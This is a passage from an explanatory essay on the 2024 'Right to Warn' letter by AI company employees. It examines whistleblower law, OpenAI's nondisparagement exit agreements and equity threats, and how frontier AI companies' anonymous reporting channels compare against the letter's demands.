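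A false claim to customers could have a similar effect. The Federal Trade Commission enforces a federal ban on deceptive business practices, and California's whistleblower statute covers suspected violations of any federal law. If the company advertised its model as fully tested, the engineer could argue that her report to a manager or to the commission was protected. The trade-secrets immunity might then also cover a confidential report to the commission. Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had already written to the commission in March 2024 to complain that his company was marketing an image generator to the general public although it produced violent and sexualised pictures.

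Bullock and Arnold describe a hypothetical company that finds its model can plan devastating cyberattacks, releases it with weak safeguards and publicly misrepresents the test results. They consider it "highly uncertain" whether this would be illegal, and they doubt that an employee fired for confidentially telling the government would have any legal recourse. They may be slightly too pessimistic about California, where she would need only reasonable cause to suspect a violation. But she would still have to identify a law that the false statement might have broken, and a court might not find her suspicion reasonable.

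Frances Haugen, whom Lessig had advised, used securities law against Facebook. She was worried about hate speech, misinformation and harm to children, but told the SEC that the company had misled investors. Several OpenAI insiders also used securities law soon after the letter, in a complaint about the company's contracts. This approach can work, but it requires employees to present a public safety concern as a financial one. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that potential whistleblowers do not want to guess whether a problem is "enough of a financial issue" for the SEC to cover them.

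The fraud route also depends on what the company has said. A company that runs no tests may have deceived nobody if it never promised any. Even the broken promise in the original example is a weak basis for a fraud claim, because a company can sincerely intend to run six weeks of tests and later change its mind. Existing law therefore helped most where a company had made definite, false claims about safety, and hardly at all where it had been careless but said nothing.

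### Lessig's argument

Lessig, who represented the group, told Gazetteer SF in June 2024 that employees needed the freedom to "identify risks that are not being appropriately dealt with". That freedom would not depend on whether the company had broken a law. Most whistleblower statutes are based on the assumption that legislators have already identified and banned the dangerous conduct. Kokotajlo told TIME that in AI there were "no rules about a lot of the potentially dangerous stuff" that companies could do. A law that protects only reports of broken rules would not cover warnings about these dangers until there were rules against them.

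Bullock and Arnold give an example of such a delay. When the music-sharing service Napster began in 1999, it was unclear whether its practices were legal. By the time courts had resolved the question, other services were using slightly different technology, and the Supreme Court did not settle their legal status until 2005. The harm was lost music sales, but six years of uncertainty about a weapon would have been much worse.

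Lessig wanted regulation as well as free speech for employees. He told Bloomberg Tax that it was naive to expect AI companies to police themselves, and he argued for well-designed regulation in an article defending California's AI safety bill, SB 1047 (Lessig 2024). Safety rules would also narrow the gap in whistleblower protection. If a law required the engineer's company to complete its biological tests, stopping early would be a violation, and California's existing statute would protect her report to a manager or a regulator. In Bloomberg Tax's *AI Whistleblowers Can’t Carry the Burden of Regulating Industry* (2025), Poppy Alexander, a lawyer for Haugen, supports protection for whistleblowers but thinks it unfair, and possibly dangerous, to make individuals solely responsible for restraining an industry.

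The difficulty with Lessig's position is that nearly everything a company does is lawful. A court can check an employee's report against a statute, but whether a risk is "not being appropriately dealt with" is a matter of judgement, and AI researchers disagree widely about which risks are serious. The "substantial and specific" standard is one compromise, since it protects reports of lawful conduct but requires evidence of a definite danger. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that lawmakers who fear for trade secrets could protect only reports made to a secure government office. Lovely proposed a similar law that would let employees report significant safety risks to Congress, with a special inspector general to receive the reports. Neither proposal would free employees to address the public, which Lessig and the signatories also wanted.

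Lessig told Gazetteer SF that existing California law already helped his clients because it treats vested options as wages, so a company cannot take them back from a departing employee for refusing to sign a nondisparagement agreement. He said the company could restrict the options only if the employee agreed to new terms. But he would not say how much risk Kokotajlo was taking by speaking, and he acknowledged that the former employees still worried about being sued. He was considering both litigation and new legislation.

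### Proving retaliation

Even an employee whose report the law protects must show that the company punished her for it. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, and a company that wants to fire a critic can often find an acceptable reason to give. Evidence of the real motive is likely to be in managers' private messages or in the memories of people who still work there.

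Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI in April 2024 shows how hard motive can be to establish. By his account, as summarised by thezvi, he gave the board a memo on weak security after a serious security incident, and the company reprimanded him for it. OpenAI later dismissed him, officially for leaking information in a document he had shared with outside researchers. Aschenbrenner says the company told him the memo was why it dismissed him instead of only warning him. That would be unusually direct evidence of motive, but it rests on his word, and a court would also have to consider the document. He might have lost even if he had proved the motive, because the Californian statute protects reports of illegality, and poor security is not necessarily illegal.

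Outsiders face the same problem in a more recent case. Sayidali and colleagues write that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to her objections. She denied the accusation. The timing is suspicious, but it isn't enough to establish why she was dismissed.

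Some statutes make retaliation easier to prove. Under Sarbanes-Oxley and California's law, an employee has to show only that her report contributed to the employer's decision to punish her. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have made the same decision without the report. In February 2024 the Supreme Court confirmed that a whistleblower suing under Sarbanes-Oxley need not prove that the employer intended to retaliate. These rules help most when the punishment is obvious. In an anonymous survey quoted by Wilson and colleagues, an AI company employee instead expected "subtle, indirect consequences." A manager might, for example, quietly give the interesting work to someone else.

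The process can also take years. John Barnett, who reported safety problems at Boeing, was covered by a whistleblower law written for aviation. The Department of Labor took nearly four years to investigate his retaliation complaint, and about three more passed before his deposition. He died by suicide in March 2024, before it was complete. Margaret Mitchell, the AI ethics researcher whom Google had dismissed, told the same Senate subcommittee as Toner that a potential whistleblower is alone against a rich company whose lawyers are ready to exploit the smallest mistake.

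## The first demand: no agreements against criticism

Retaliation law helps an employee only after she has spoken and suffered for it. OpenAI's exit agreement discouraged former employees from speaking at all. The letter's first demand is plainly a response to that agreement, since it calls for an end to contracts and financial threats that suppress risk-related criticism. OpenAI had conceded much of this demand twelve days before the letter came out, after two articles on the news site Vox.

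### How the exit agreement worked

Vox published the first article, Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024), on 17 May 2024. Piper had seen the agreement and described its terms. Her second report for Vox, on 22 May, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. For an employee with vested equity, which OpenAI called "units", the process went like this:

1. On leaving, she received a letter telling her to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days if she wanted to keep her vested units. A release of this kind gives up the right to sue an employer over past events, and companies often ask for one.
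2. The document OpenAI gave her to sign went much further. In it she promised not to criticise the company for the rest of her life.
3. She also promised to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so she could not explain her silence.
4. If she broke these promises, she could lose her vested units and owe OpenAI damages for any harm she had caused it.
5. If she refused to sign, she could lose the units when the 60 days ran out.

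In two cases that Vox reviewed, the papers expired after seven days. One employee asked for another week and was told that the agreement "requires your signature within 7 days". Another asked for two more weeks and was warned that not signing could affect their equity, but also assured that OpenAI was "just doing things by the book". California law gives departing employees at least five business days to consult a lawyer about such an agreement, so seven calendar days was roughly the legal minimum. Most of the former employees gave in and signed.

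The ban on criticism covered "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements", according to extracts in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It could therefore cover true criticism as well as defamation, which is already unlawful. Piper, quoted by the Whistleblowers Blog, thought a former employee might break the agreement by telling a friend that OpenAI's latest research paper was poor. That reading is probably too strict, because the clause applied only to statements made "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". A blog post accusing the company of neglecting safety would have been a much clearer breach.

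A court probably would not have enforced the agreement. A contractual promise normally binds a person only if she gets something in return, which lawyers call consideration, and OpenAI's agreement offered departing employees equity they had already earned. By Leopold Aschenbrenner's account, as thezvi reports it, OpenAI dismissed him just before his first equity vested and offered him nearly $1 million of it if he signed the exit papers. He refused, but unlike those employees, he was offered something he did not yet own. Beth Barnes, who signed when she left OpenAI, later received legal advice that her whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable. But an employee who wanted to test this would have had to risk her equity.

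Not everyone who signed such an agreement felt silenced. Barnes had assumed the clause could not cover reasonable, factual criticism, and said fear of losing money never influenced her. She thought signing had probably affected her in another way, because she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that AI companies would trust her with confidential information.

The secrecy clause also did a separate harm by preventing outsiders from knowing who had signed. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, including some who now tested AI models or advised governments. The figure came from an incomplete list of former staff, and several people on the list replied that they had never signed. Jacob Hilton, who had been under one of the agreements himself, objected that officials and evaluators usually avoid attacking individual companies anyway,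 to look impartial. He still thought it was highly inappropriate for OpenAI to have issued the agreements so widely and in secret.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo did not sign the agreement. By his estimate, this put about $1.7 million of equity at risk, which was 85 per cent of his family's net worth, according to *OpenAI exodus*. In his statement of 4 June, he wrote that he and his wife had "thought hard about it" and decided that his freedom to speak mattered more. He told OpenAI that he considered the policy unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

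Piper's first article treated Kokotajlo's equity as lost, but he kept it, probably because OpenAI abandoned the policy in late May. He had resigned in April, so his 60 days to sign would not have run out until June. OpenAI's main defence, which it has made repeatedly, is that it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and no known case contradicts this. But OpenAI would seldom have needed to carry out a threat that persuaded nearly everyone to sign, and Kokotajlo's refusal, the only well-known one, became public before his deadline.

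### What Altman knew

Sam Altman apologised on 18 May, the day after the first article. He wrote that the provision about cancelling equity should never have been in any OpenAI document, and added, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

Vox then published documents that were hard to reconcile with these apologies. Kwon had signed a separation letter that plainly stated the 60-day condition. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the nondisparagement agreement. Altman had signed the incorporation documents, dated 10 April 2023, for the holding company that managed employees' equity. Those documents stated that former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a release within 60 days. They also allowed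 OpenAI to reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, at its "sole and absolute discretion".

OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether Altman's statement contradicted the documents. The statement may be literally true, since chief executives sign many long documents that lawyers have drafted for them, and his signature does not prove that he had read the clauses. It is much harder to believe that the policy was an oversight by the company as a whole. When one former employee hired a lawyer and challenged the threat to cancel his equity, OpenAI sent him new papers with a different threat, that he would be unable to sell the equity. Vox could not establish who at OpenAI chose the second threat.

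### The release notices

OpenAI announced the reversal on 22 May, saying it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its "standard departure paperwork" and release former employees from the ones they had signed, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It wrote to former staff the next day. Hilton said OpenAI also withdrew a term in the agreements employees signed on joining that had put their vested equity at risk if OpenAI dismissed them for "cause", which included a breach of confidentiality.

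The notices were firmer about equity than about criticism. CNBC (2024) saw one promising that OpenAI "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any Vested Units". William Saunders's notice said only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement itself. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, before it paid staff in equity, received a different notice, which stated that OpenAI "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision".

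Unlike a release, which gives up the company's right to enforce the contract, a statement of intention leaves the contract in force, and the company's intentions may change under a new chief executive or after a damaging news story. If OpenAI sued someone who had relied on its notice, she would have a good defence, since courts dislike letting a company punish conduct it has said it will tolerate. But she would have to make that argument as a defendant, with legal bills to pay. The letter's signatories had asked for a commitment not to enforce such agreements, which is a little more than OpenAI gave Saunders.

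Schlatter's wording was stronger but covered less. It freed him from two clauses but not the secrecy clause, so he could criticise OpenAI but, as far as he could tell, could not reveal that he had been forbidden to. He wrote to the company for permission and got it. Saunders's notice applied to the whole agreement, and he assumed it included the secrecy clause. Barnes noticed that her agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties, which made the legal status of an email from OpenAI unclear.

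By early June 2024 only five people had publicly said that OpenAI had released them, so *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* doubted that the notices had gone to everyone. Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" the company had widely withdrawn the contract. She had known about six former employees before the reversal, all of whom had since been released, and she saw no reason OpenAI would have singled them out. People who signed before 2019 did not always receive a notice, but the ones she knew of could get a release by asking. Her sample was small, but she was in touch with many former employees and had little reason to flatter OpenAI. In August 2024 Altman wrote that the company had "voided" the terms in May, a stronger word than the one in Saunders's notice.

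The exception for mutual agreements matters more than its size suggests. In a mutual agreement, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing "a majority" of past employees, and Piper believed the rest included Ilya Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic who had come from OpenAI. Such people can negotiate and get something for their silence, so the arrangement is fairer than the standard one. But they are also among the people who know most about how OpenAI's leaders have handled safety, and the first demand makes no exception for them.

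### Who may sell, and how much

A promise not to cancel equity is worth less if the owner cannot sell it. The second threat that Vox uncovered was to keep former employees from selling. In the later papers, OpenAI warned the former employee that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events", and the incorporation documents let the company decide who could take part. OpenAI could therefore make someone's equity almost worthless to them for years while truthfully saying that it had never taken any away. Barnes, who sold all of hers in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest, recalled that chances to sell came only occasionally and that OpenAI had not let her donate the units or give them to a colleague.

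Even former employees in good standing could sell less equity than current ones. CNBC, quoted by thezvi, reported that in at least two tender offers, former employees could sell up to $2 million and current employees up to $10 million. At those limits, a former employee with $10 million of units would have needed five offers, and the company's goodwill throughout, to sell what a current employee could sell in one.

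OpenAI could also buy people out against their will. One document allowed it to redeem anyone's units "at any time" for cash equal to their "Fair Market Value". This alarmed former employees because, whenever they received units, they had filed a US tax form giving the units' fair market value as $0. That figure probably reflected the tax treatment of a share in future profits, and OpenAI would have struggled to defend it as the price of units that investors were buying for large sums. OpenAI answered that it had never required anyone to sell at $0, but thezvi pointed out that this did not rule out doing so later.

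In a carefully worded first assurance about tender offers, a company spokesperson told Vox that former employees had "historically" been able to sell "at the same price" wherever they worked, and "we don't expect that to change". This was compatible with the unequal limits because it covered only the price, not the amount they could sell, and it was only an expectation. In late May, one former employee wrote to OpenAI to ask whether it would exclude anyone from tender offers under any circumstances, and had received no answer when CNBC reported this.

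Former employees' position improved after the letter. In late June 2024 OpenAI told its shareholders that current and former staff would have the same sales limit and could sell at the same time. Former employees took part in a sale in October 2025 that valued the company at $500 billion. When the company restructured that month, it also replaced the units with ordinary stock. These changes remove the most obvious penalty for leaving. They are not quite the commitment Piper had called for in May 2024, which was never to exclude anyone from a sale for criticising the company or refusing to sign something. OpenAI is not unusual in having the power to exclude people from sales. thezvi cites Rippling, a software company that barred former employees who worked for its competitors from selling their shares.

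### The complaint to the SEC

Some of OpenAI's critics thought the agreements were illegal as well as unfair. Rule 21F-17, which the SEC adopted in 2011 under the Dodd-Frank Act, forbids anyone to "impede" a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement to stop such a report breaks the rule. The SEC can penalise a company for the wording of its contracts, even without finding an employee who was silenced. The rule also applies to private companies. In 2023 Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, paid $225,000 because its exit agreements required employees to give up any reward for reporting to the SEC.

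In July 2024 a group of OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, to investigate the company under this rule. They alleged that its nondisparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC, and that staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities and had to waive their right to a whistleblower's reward. They wanted the SEC to inspect every agreement, fine OpenAI for each improper one, and make the company tell staff about their rights.

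According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected "employees' rights to make protected disclosures" and that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms. Removing the terms is relevant to how severe a penalty should be, but it does not answer the allegation, since a company can break the rule simply by having people sign. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan, both Democrats, wrote to Altman about OpenAI's routine use of the clauses.

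The SEC does not appear to have penalized OpenAI. This is little evidence about the merits, because the SEC does not usually announce investigations that it closes without charges. Even a complete victory would have given the letter's signatories only a small part of what they wanted, because Rule 21F-17 protects only reports to the SEC about possible securities violations. Former employees would have been no freer to tell the public that OpenAI was neglecting safety.

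### What the companies say now

Anthropic has made the most explicit promise. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which the company rewrote in 2026, rules out nondisparagement obligations that could "impede or discourage" current employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns about the company. Any nondisparagement clause in an agreement must exclude safety concerns, and the person bound by it may reveal that the clause exists.

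In mid-2024 Anthropic acknowledged that it had routinely put nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. It said it had never tied them to vested equity and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns. Neel Nanda, who signed the letter, was one of those affected. He explained in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had accepted a cash payment for agreeing to such terms when he left Anthropic in 2022, and that the company released him from both the nondisparagement and the secrecy clauses after he asked. He was still bound by them when he said, at the letter's launch, that he had no particular criticism of how his former employers treated whistleblowers. There is no sign that he was holding anything back, but readers could not have known at the time that he had promised not to criticise one of those employers.

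Anthropic's promise is narrower than the letter's demand because it covers only "safety concerns". The letter's list of risks begins with entrenched inequality, and a former employee who accused Anthropic of worsening inequality could not be sure that the promise protected her. The promise is also part of a policy rather than a term in each employee's contract, so the board can change it. Anthropic (2023) lists four versions of the policy between February and May 2026, but the nondisparagement promise dates from October 2024 and appears in all of them.

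OpenAI has put more effort into its procedures for reporting concerns. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) promises to protect employees who raise concerns in good faith from retaliation. *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), by the AI whistleblower support group AIWI, calls it the most comprehensive policy of its kind at any frontier AI company. OpenAI's May 2024 commitment on nondisparagement applied to "standard" departure papers, so the company can still ask for nondisparagement in a negotiated settlement. OpenAI also emphasises that former employees must still keep trade secrets, so the reversal lets them share their opinions more freely than their evidence.

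Google DeepMind and xAI do not appear to have made any public promise about nondisparagement agreements. xAI's August 2025 risk management framework mentions protection for employees who warn government agencies of imminent threats to public safety, which is different from letting them criticise the company. The lack of a promise does not prove that either company uses such agreements, and outsiders cannot check because employees' contracts are private.

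In March 2025 Meta went to arbitration to enforce a nondisparagement clause in the 2017 severance agreement of Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. It obtained an emergency order that stopped her from promoting her memoir about the company. Meta called the book false and defamatory. Because the memoir is mainly about Facebook's politics and conduct, not the dangers of AI, enforcing the clause might not have violated the letter's first demand even if Meta had accepted it. In April 2025, while the order still barred her from promoting the book, Wynn-Williams testified to a Senate subcommittee about Meta's dealings with China, including on AI.

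Of the five companies, only Anthropic has a standing public commitment close to what the signatories asked for. OpenAI has met most of the demand in practice for most of its former employees, and no longer makes equity conditional on silence. It made its main concession before the letter, in response to Piper's reporting and anger among its own staff, so the letter deserves little credit for that. Equal treatment of former employees in tender offers came three weeks after the letter, but CNBC's reporting was also putting pressure on the company by then, and it is hard to say whether the letter or the reporting mattered more.

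## The second demand: an anonymous way to raise concerns

Former OpenAI employees can now criticise the company without losing their shares, but many people who notice a problem at work would rather report it quietly and keep their jobs. *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* asked each company for a "verifiably anonymous" way for current and former employees to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation. thezvi thought this demand should be "entirely uncontroversial". Thirty months after the letter, no frontier AI company appears to have met it in full.

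### How an anonymous channel works

An anonymous report differs from a confidential one, in which somebody learns the employee's name and promises to keep it secret. If nobody learns the name, nobody can leak it or give it up under pressure. The signatories wanted the anonymity to be verifiable, so that employees would not have to take their employer's word for it.

How well a reporting system protects anonymity depends largely on who runs it. A company that puts a reporting form on its own servers can record who visits it. An outside provider can receive the reports instead and pass on only the text. But the company pays the provider, so employees also need to know what the contract allows the company to see.

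A report's metadata, the technical traces it leaves, can identify the sender even if the text doesn't. Her IP address reveals which network she used, and she may have sent the report when few people were at work. If she files it from a company laptop, her employer may have a log of every site she opened. An attached document may contain the name of the last person to edit it, and the company may know who downloaded it that week. An employee can reduce these risks by using her own device and describing documents instead of attaching them.

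Investigators usually have questions, and an anonymous reporter needs a way to answer them. A good system gives her a random password when she files the report. She can log in later, read the questions and reply without giving an email address.

A company could make all this verifiable by letting an outside auditor inspect the software, the logs and the provider's contract. The auditor might also submit test reports and challenge the company's security staff to trace them.

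Even perfect software cannot protect a reporter if the facts in her report identify her. Take the engineer whose company promised six weeks of biological safety tests and stopped after ten days. Suppose the company has 1,000 employees, but only the engineer, three colleagues and the manager who stopped the tests know that they ended early. If she reports this through a flawless system, the manager still has only four suspects instead of 999, or just one if she was the only person who objected at the time. She could write only that "testing is sometimes rushed", which might have come from anyone, but then nobody could investigate it. OpenAI warns in its policy that it may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague.

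This is a good reason to want recipients outside the company. A regulator with the power to inspect could ask for the test records of the company's last six models, as if for a routine check, and find the ten-day test without revealing that anyone had complained. The company's own compliance staff would probably have to question one of the five. An independent expert organisation could judge whether ten days was enough, which few directors or officials could do alone.

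The board can overrule a chief executive, but an employee who writes to it under her own name risks a reprimand like the one Leopold Aschenbrenner says he received.

### The hotlines of June 2024

In its reply to the letter, OpenAI cited its Integrity Line, a round-the-clock hotline it had introduced shortly before, in April 2024 (OpenAI, 2026). The company's compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams handle reports of possible violations, and "certain issues" may also go to the board's Audit Committee. Of the three recipients the letter named for concerns, reports could therefore reach only the board, and only if staff chose to pass them on.

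Anthropic had a narrower channel, announced in its 2024 post *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy*. Employees could anonymously report concerns about how the company was carrying out that policy, which contains its rules for testing and safeguarding dangerous models. Reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, and not directly to any of the three recipients the letter called for.

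### What the companies have published since

OpenAI published a three-page policy on raising concerns in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page version in January 2026. An employee with a safety concern can now take it to the compliance team or use the Integrity Line, which the same team manages. Compliance staff discuss the concern with experts on the subject, and may then decide that the right people are already dealing with it or pass it to senior leaders, an internal safety group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. If the employee reported anonymously, compliance staff use the line to tell her when the review is over.

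OpenAI also states that it has "no way to access the metadata" of anonymous reports to work out who sent them. If true, this meets an important part of the demand, but the company does not explain how an employee could verify that the line is anonymous.

The policy covers almost everything the signatories worried about. It defines an "AI Safety Concern" as any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society, and its examples include biased outputs and gaps in safety testing. The procedure for these concerns is looser than the one for misconduct. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days, but it sets no such time frames for safety concerns. They therefore apply to a report that a colleague deliberately broke a safety policy, which counts as misconduct, but not to a report of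 a new danger that breaks no policy.

OpenAI's policy applies to people who work for the company, including contractors and interns, but mentions former employees only in an appendix on the European Union. The Integrity Line has a public web address, so a former employee in California could probably use it, but OpenAI has not promised to protect her if she does.

Under OpenAI's policy, employees are "always free" to report to an outside authority without telling the company, and the policy links to the California attorney general's hotline. That may be all an employee needs to reach a regulator, since she is unlikely to want her report to pass through the company first. The policy does not name an independent expert organisation.

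Anthropic took longer to publish anything. In November 2025 it still listed its policy as non-public in its survey answers, which appear in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). It published a policy in December 2025, shortly before a Californian law began to require anonymous internal channels at large AI developers. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) pointed out that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Employees report anonymously through a tool from an outside company, NAVEX, and can open it from a personal device or after leaving Anthropic. Reports still go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer.

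Anthropic posted an updated version on 24 March 2026, adding reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach. A separate policy on violations of law and company standards remains internal. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* lists two other channels for safety concerns, an emergency alert system and a general forum, but describes only the channel for breaches of the company's scaling policy as anonymous. An engineer who thinks Anthropic has skipped a test required by the scaling policy therefore has a well-designed way to report it, but it is much less clear where she could anonymously object that the policy requires too few tests.

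Other companies have published less. Google has a code of conduct with reporting channels and a promise of no retaliation, but Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Meta keeps its main policy internal and is writing procedures for AI risks. Its employees will be able to report anonymously, but the reports will go to an internal governance office and two executives.

### Outside assessments

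The most detailed comparison of companies' whistleblowing policies is in the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The institute scored nine companies' policies from 0 to 10 on 29 items, drawn mainly from international standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive. It relied on public documents and the companies' own survey answers, and gave zero where it found no information. A separate panel graded the companies on safety more broadly. Its members included Stuart Russell, who endorsed the letter.

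These are the overall scores for five of the companies, with the items closest to the letter's demand:

| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Fully anonymous reporting with secure two-way messages | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel operated by an outside provider | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Separate channel for reports about senior executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
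| Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Regular outside audit of the reporting system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The other four companies, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba and Mistral, averaged 0.5 or less.

OpenAI's zero for anonymous reporting looks like a mistake. The company explicitly offers anonymous two-way communication in its policy, and AIWI counted this among the strengths of the policy's 2024 version. Full marks on this item would raise OpenAI's average only from 5.4 to about 5.6, because it is one of eight items in its category and the institute appears to weight its five categories equally.

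The institute may have been too generous in giving OpenAI full marks for a channel for reporting concerns about senior executives. AIWI found no separate process for such cases in OpenAI's 2026 policy. The institute may have relied on OpenAI's survey answer that employees could report to a director or a board committee.

Google's score of 5.6 is also based largely on its own answers about a policy that outsiders cannot read. Google gave those answers in the previous survey and told the institute that nothing had changed since. It got only 2 out of 10 for making the policy accessible.

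All nine companies scored zero for outside audits, the most obvious way to verify anonymity, and for measuring how well their reporting systems work. The institute gave a zero when information was missing, so some companies may do these things privately, but a secret audit does little to reassure an employee deciding whether to trust a hotline.

AIWI reviewed OpenAI's policies in more depth. It compared the 2024 version with the European directive and with principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. Specialists checked the analysis, including Wim Vandekerckhove, who led work on the international standard for whistleblowing systems. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations. In its preliminary assessment of the 2026 policy, it found that OpenAI had at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun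 the revision before it received the advice, so the advice may account for only some of the changes.

Several of the remaining gaps concern independence. AIWI could not tell how free the compliance team was from the legal department and senior executives. An employee who disagrees with the team's decision has no stated right to appeal and no direct route to the board's safety committee.

AIWI also runs the Publish Your Policies campaign, which began in July 2025 with more than 35 signatories, including former AI company employees and legal scholars. Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025), the German organisation that hosts AIWI, connected the campaign to the letter in its press release. The campaigners want companies to publish their policies, and then to publish evidence that the policies work. Publication would help staff as well as outsiders. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees do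 not know, understand or trust their company's policy.

Karl Koch, who leads AIWI, calls publishing figures on reports and their outcomes "Level 2 transparency". When Anthropic was about to publish its whistleblowing policy, Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that OpenAI had not committed to this. Anthropic has since promised internal and external reviews of compliance with its policy. It had earlier given the evaluator METR some informal information about how much staff used its system. The Future of Life Institute notes that large companies in other fields, such as Volkswagen and Siemens, are far more open about their systems, and that some publish annual statistics. AI companies could publish such statistics without identifying anyone if they left out details when there were very few reports.

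### Help outside the companies

*Call on AI Companies*, the campaign's appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that internal channels have to work because most employees try them first. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 75 per cent of whistleblowers with successful cases in 2021 had first reported internally, and that the people in 95 per cent of the retaliation cases the commission documented had done the same.

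Taken at face value, these figures imply that internal reporters were about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who went straight to the commission. The estimate is unreliable, because people who win cases may differ from people whose employers punish them. But internal reporters probably do face more retaliation, since a company cannot easily punish someone for a report it has not heard about.

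The National Whistleblower Center, a nonprofit led by the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn, generally advises people to avoid internal channels, especially those run by a legal department, because company lawyers have to act in the company's interest. Kohn is not neutral, but he is right about the lawyers' duty. AIWI advises consulting an independent lawyer before reporting anything serious.

AIWI's Contact Hub puts people in touch with free legal advice and specialised nonprofits such as Psst.org, which supports whistleblowers in the technology industry. AIWI also offers grants for whistleblowers' defence. Through its Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously put questions to independent experts they help choose.

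Third Opinion is for questions that reveal no confidential information. The engineer could ask whether ten days is normally enough to test a model for dangerous biological knowledge, and a biologist could give her a useful answer. But the biologist could not tell her whether her company's model was dangerous without seeing the test results, which she may not share. She could tell a lawyer more, but a lawyer might know little about biology. None of these organisations can demand a company's records or stop it from dismissing an employee. No frontier AI company appears to have accepted any of them as the independent recipient that the signatories wanted.

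Without an agreed recipient, employees can get into trouble for talking to outside experts even when their jobs require it. In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah, Koch (2026) discusses three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in autumn 2026. One had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". They deny going beyond their jobs, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, says he was told that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Koch, who helps whistleblowers for a living, naturally takes the researchers' side, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. But an agreed channel to an independent organisation would have made clearer in advance what staff could share and with whom.

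### False reports and reports nobody can check

The main objection to anonymous channels is that they make it easy to lie. An employee with a grudge could accuse a rival of hiding test results, and the rival would not know whom to answer. If a hotline has a public web address, a competitor could use it to send a company's safety team looking for a problem that does not exist. OpenAI withdraws its protection from people who knowingly make false reports, but this does little to deter someone it cannot identify.

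The best reply is that a report is only a reason to investigate. If the engineer writes that the biological tests stopped after ten days, the investigator can check the test records without knowing who she is. If the records are hard to find, he can use the reporting system to ask her where to look. He can also keep an accusation against a named person private until he has evidence for it.

This reply is weaker when the concern is a matter of judgement. Suppose an employee reports that managers have become careless about safety. The investigator will want to know whether the complaint comes from an experienced tester or from someone who has just lost an argument about a launch date, and he can't learn that from logs. He could interview the whole team without mentioning the complaint, but an employee with this kind of concern may have to give her name to be taken seriously.

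Reports from impostors are easier to prevent. With a cryptographic technique called a blind signature, a company can certify a secret code for each employee without seeing the code. When a report arrives with a valid code, the company knows that the sender has worked there but not who the sender is. Employees could keep their codes after leaving, which would also give former employees the access the signatories asked for.

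## The third and fourth demands: open criticism and confidential information

The last two demands in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* are for employees who want to speak openly, or who have reported concerns through official channels, anonymous or not, and seen no action. The third would let them criticise their company in public as long as they protected its secrets. The fourth would protect them if, as a last resort, they published confidential information. A company could accept the third without giving up much. The fourth drew the sharpest criticism from inside the industry, and no frontier AI company appears to have accepted it.

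### Where one demand ends and the other begins

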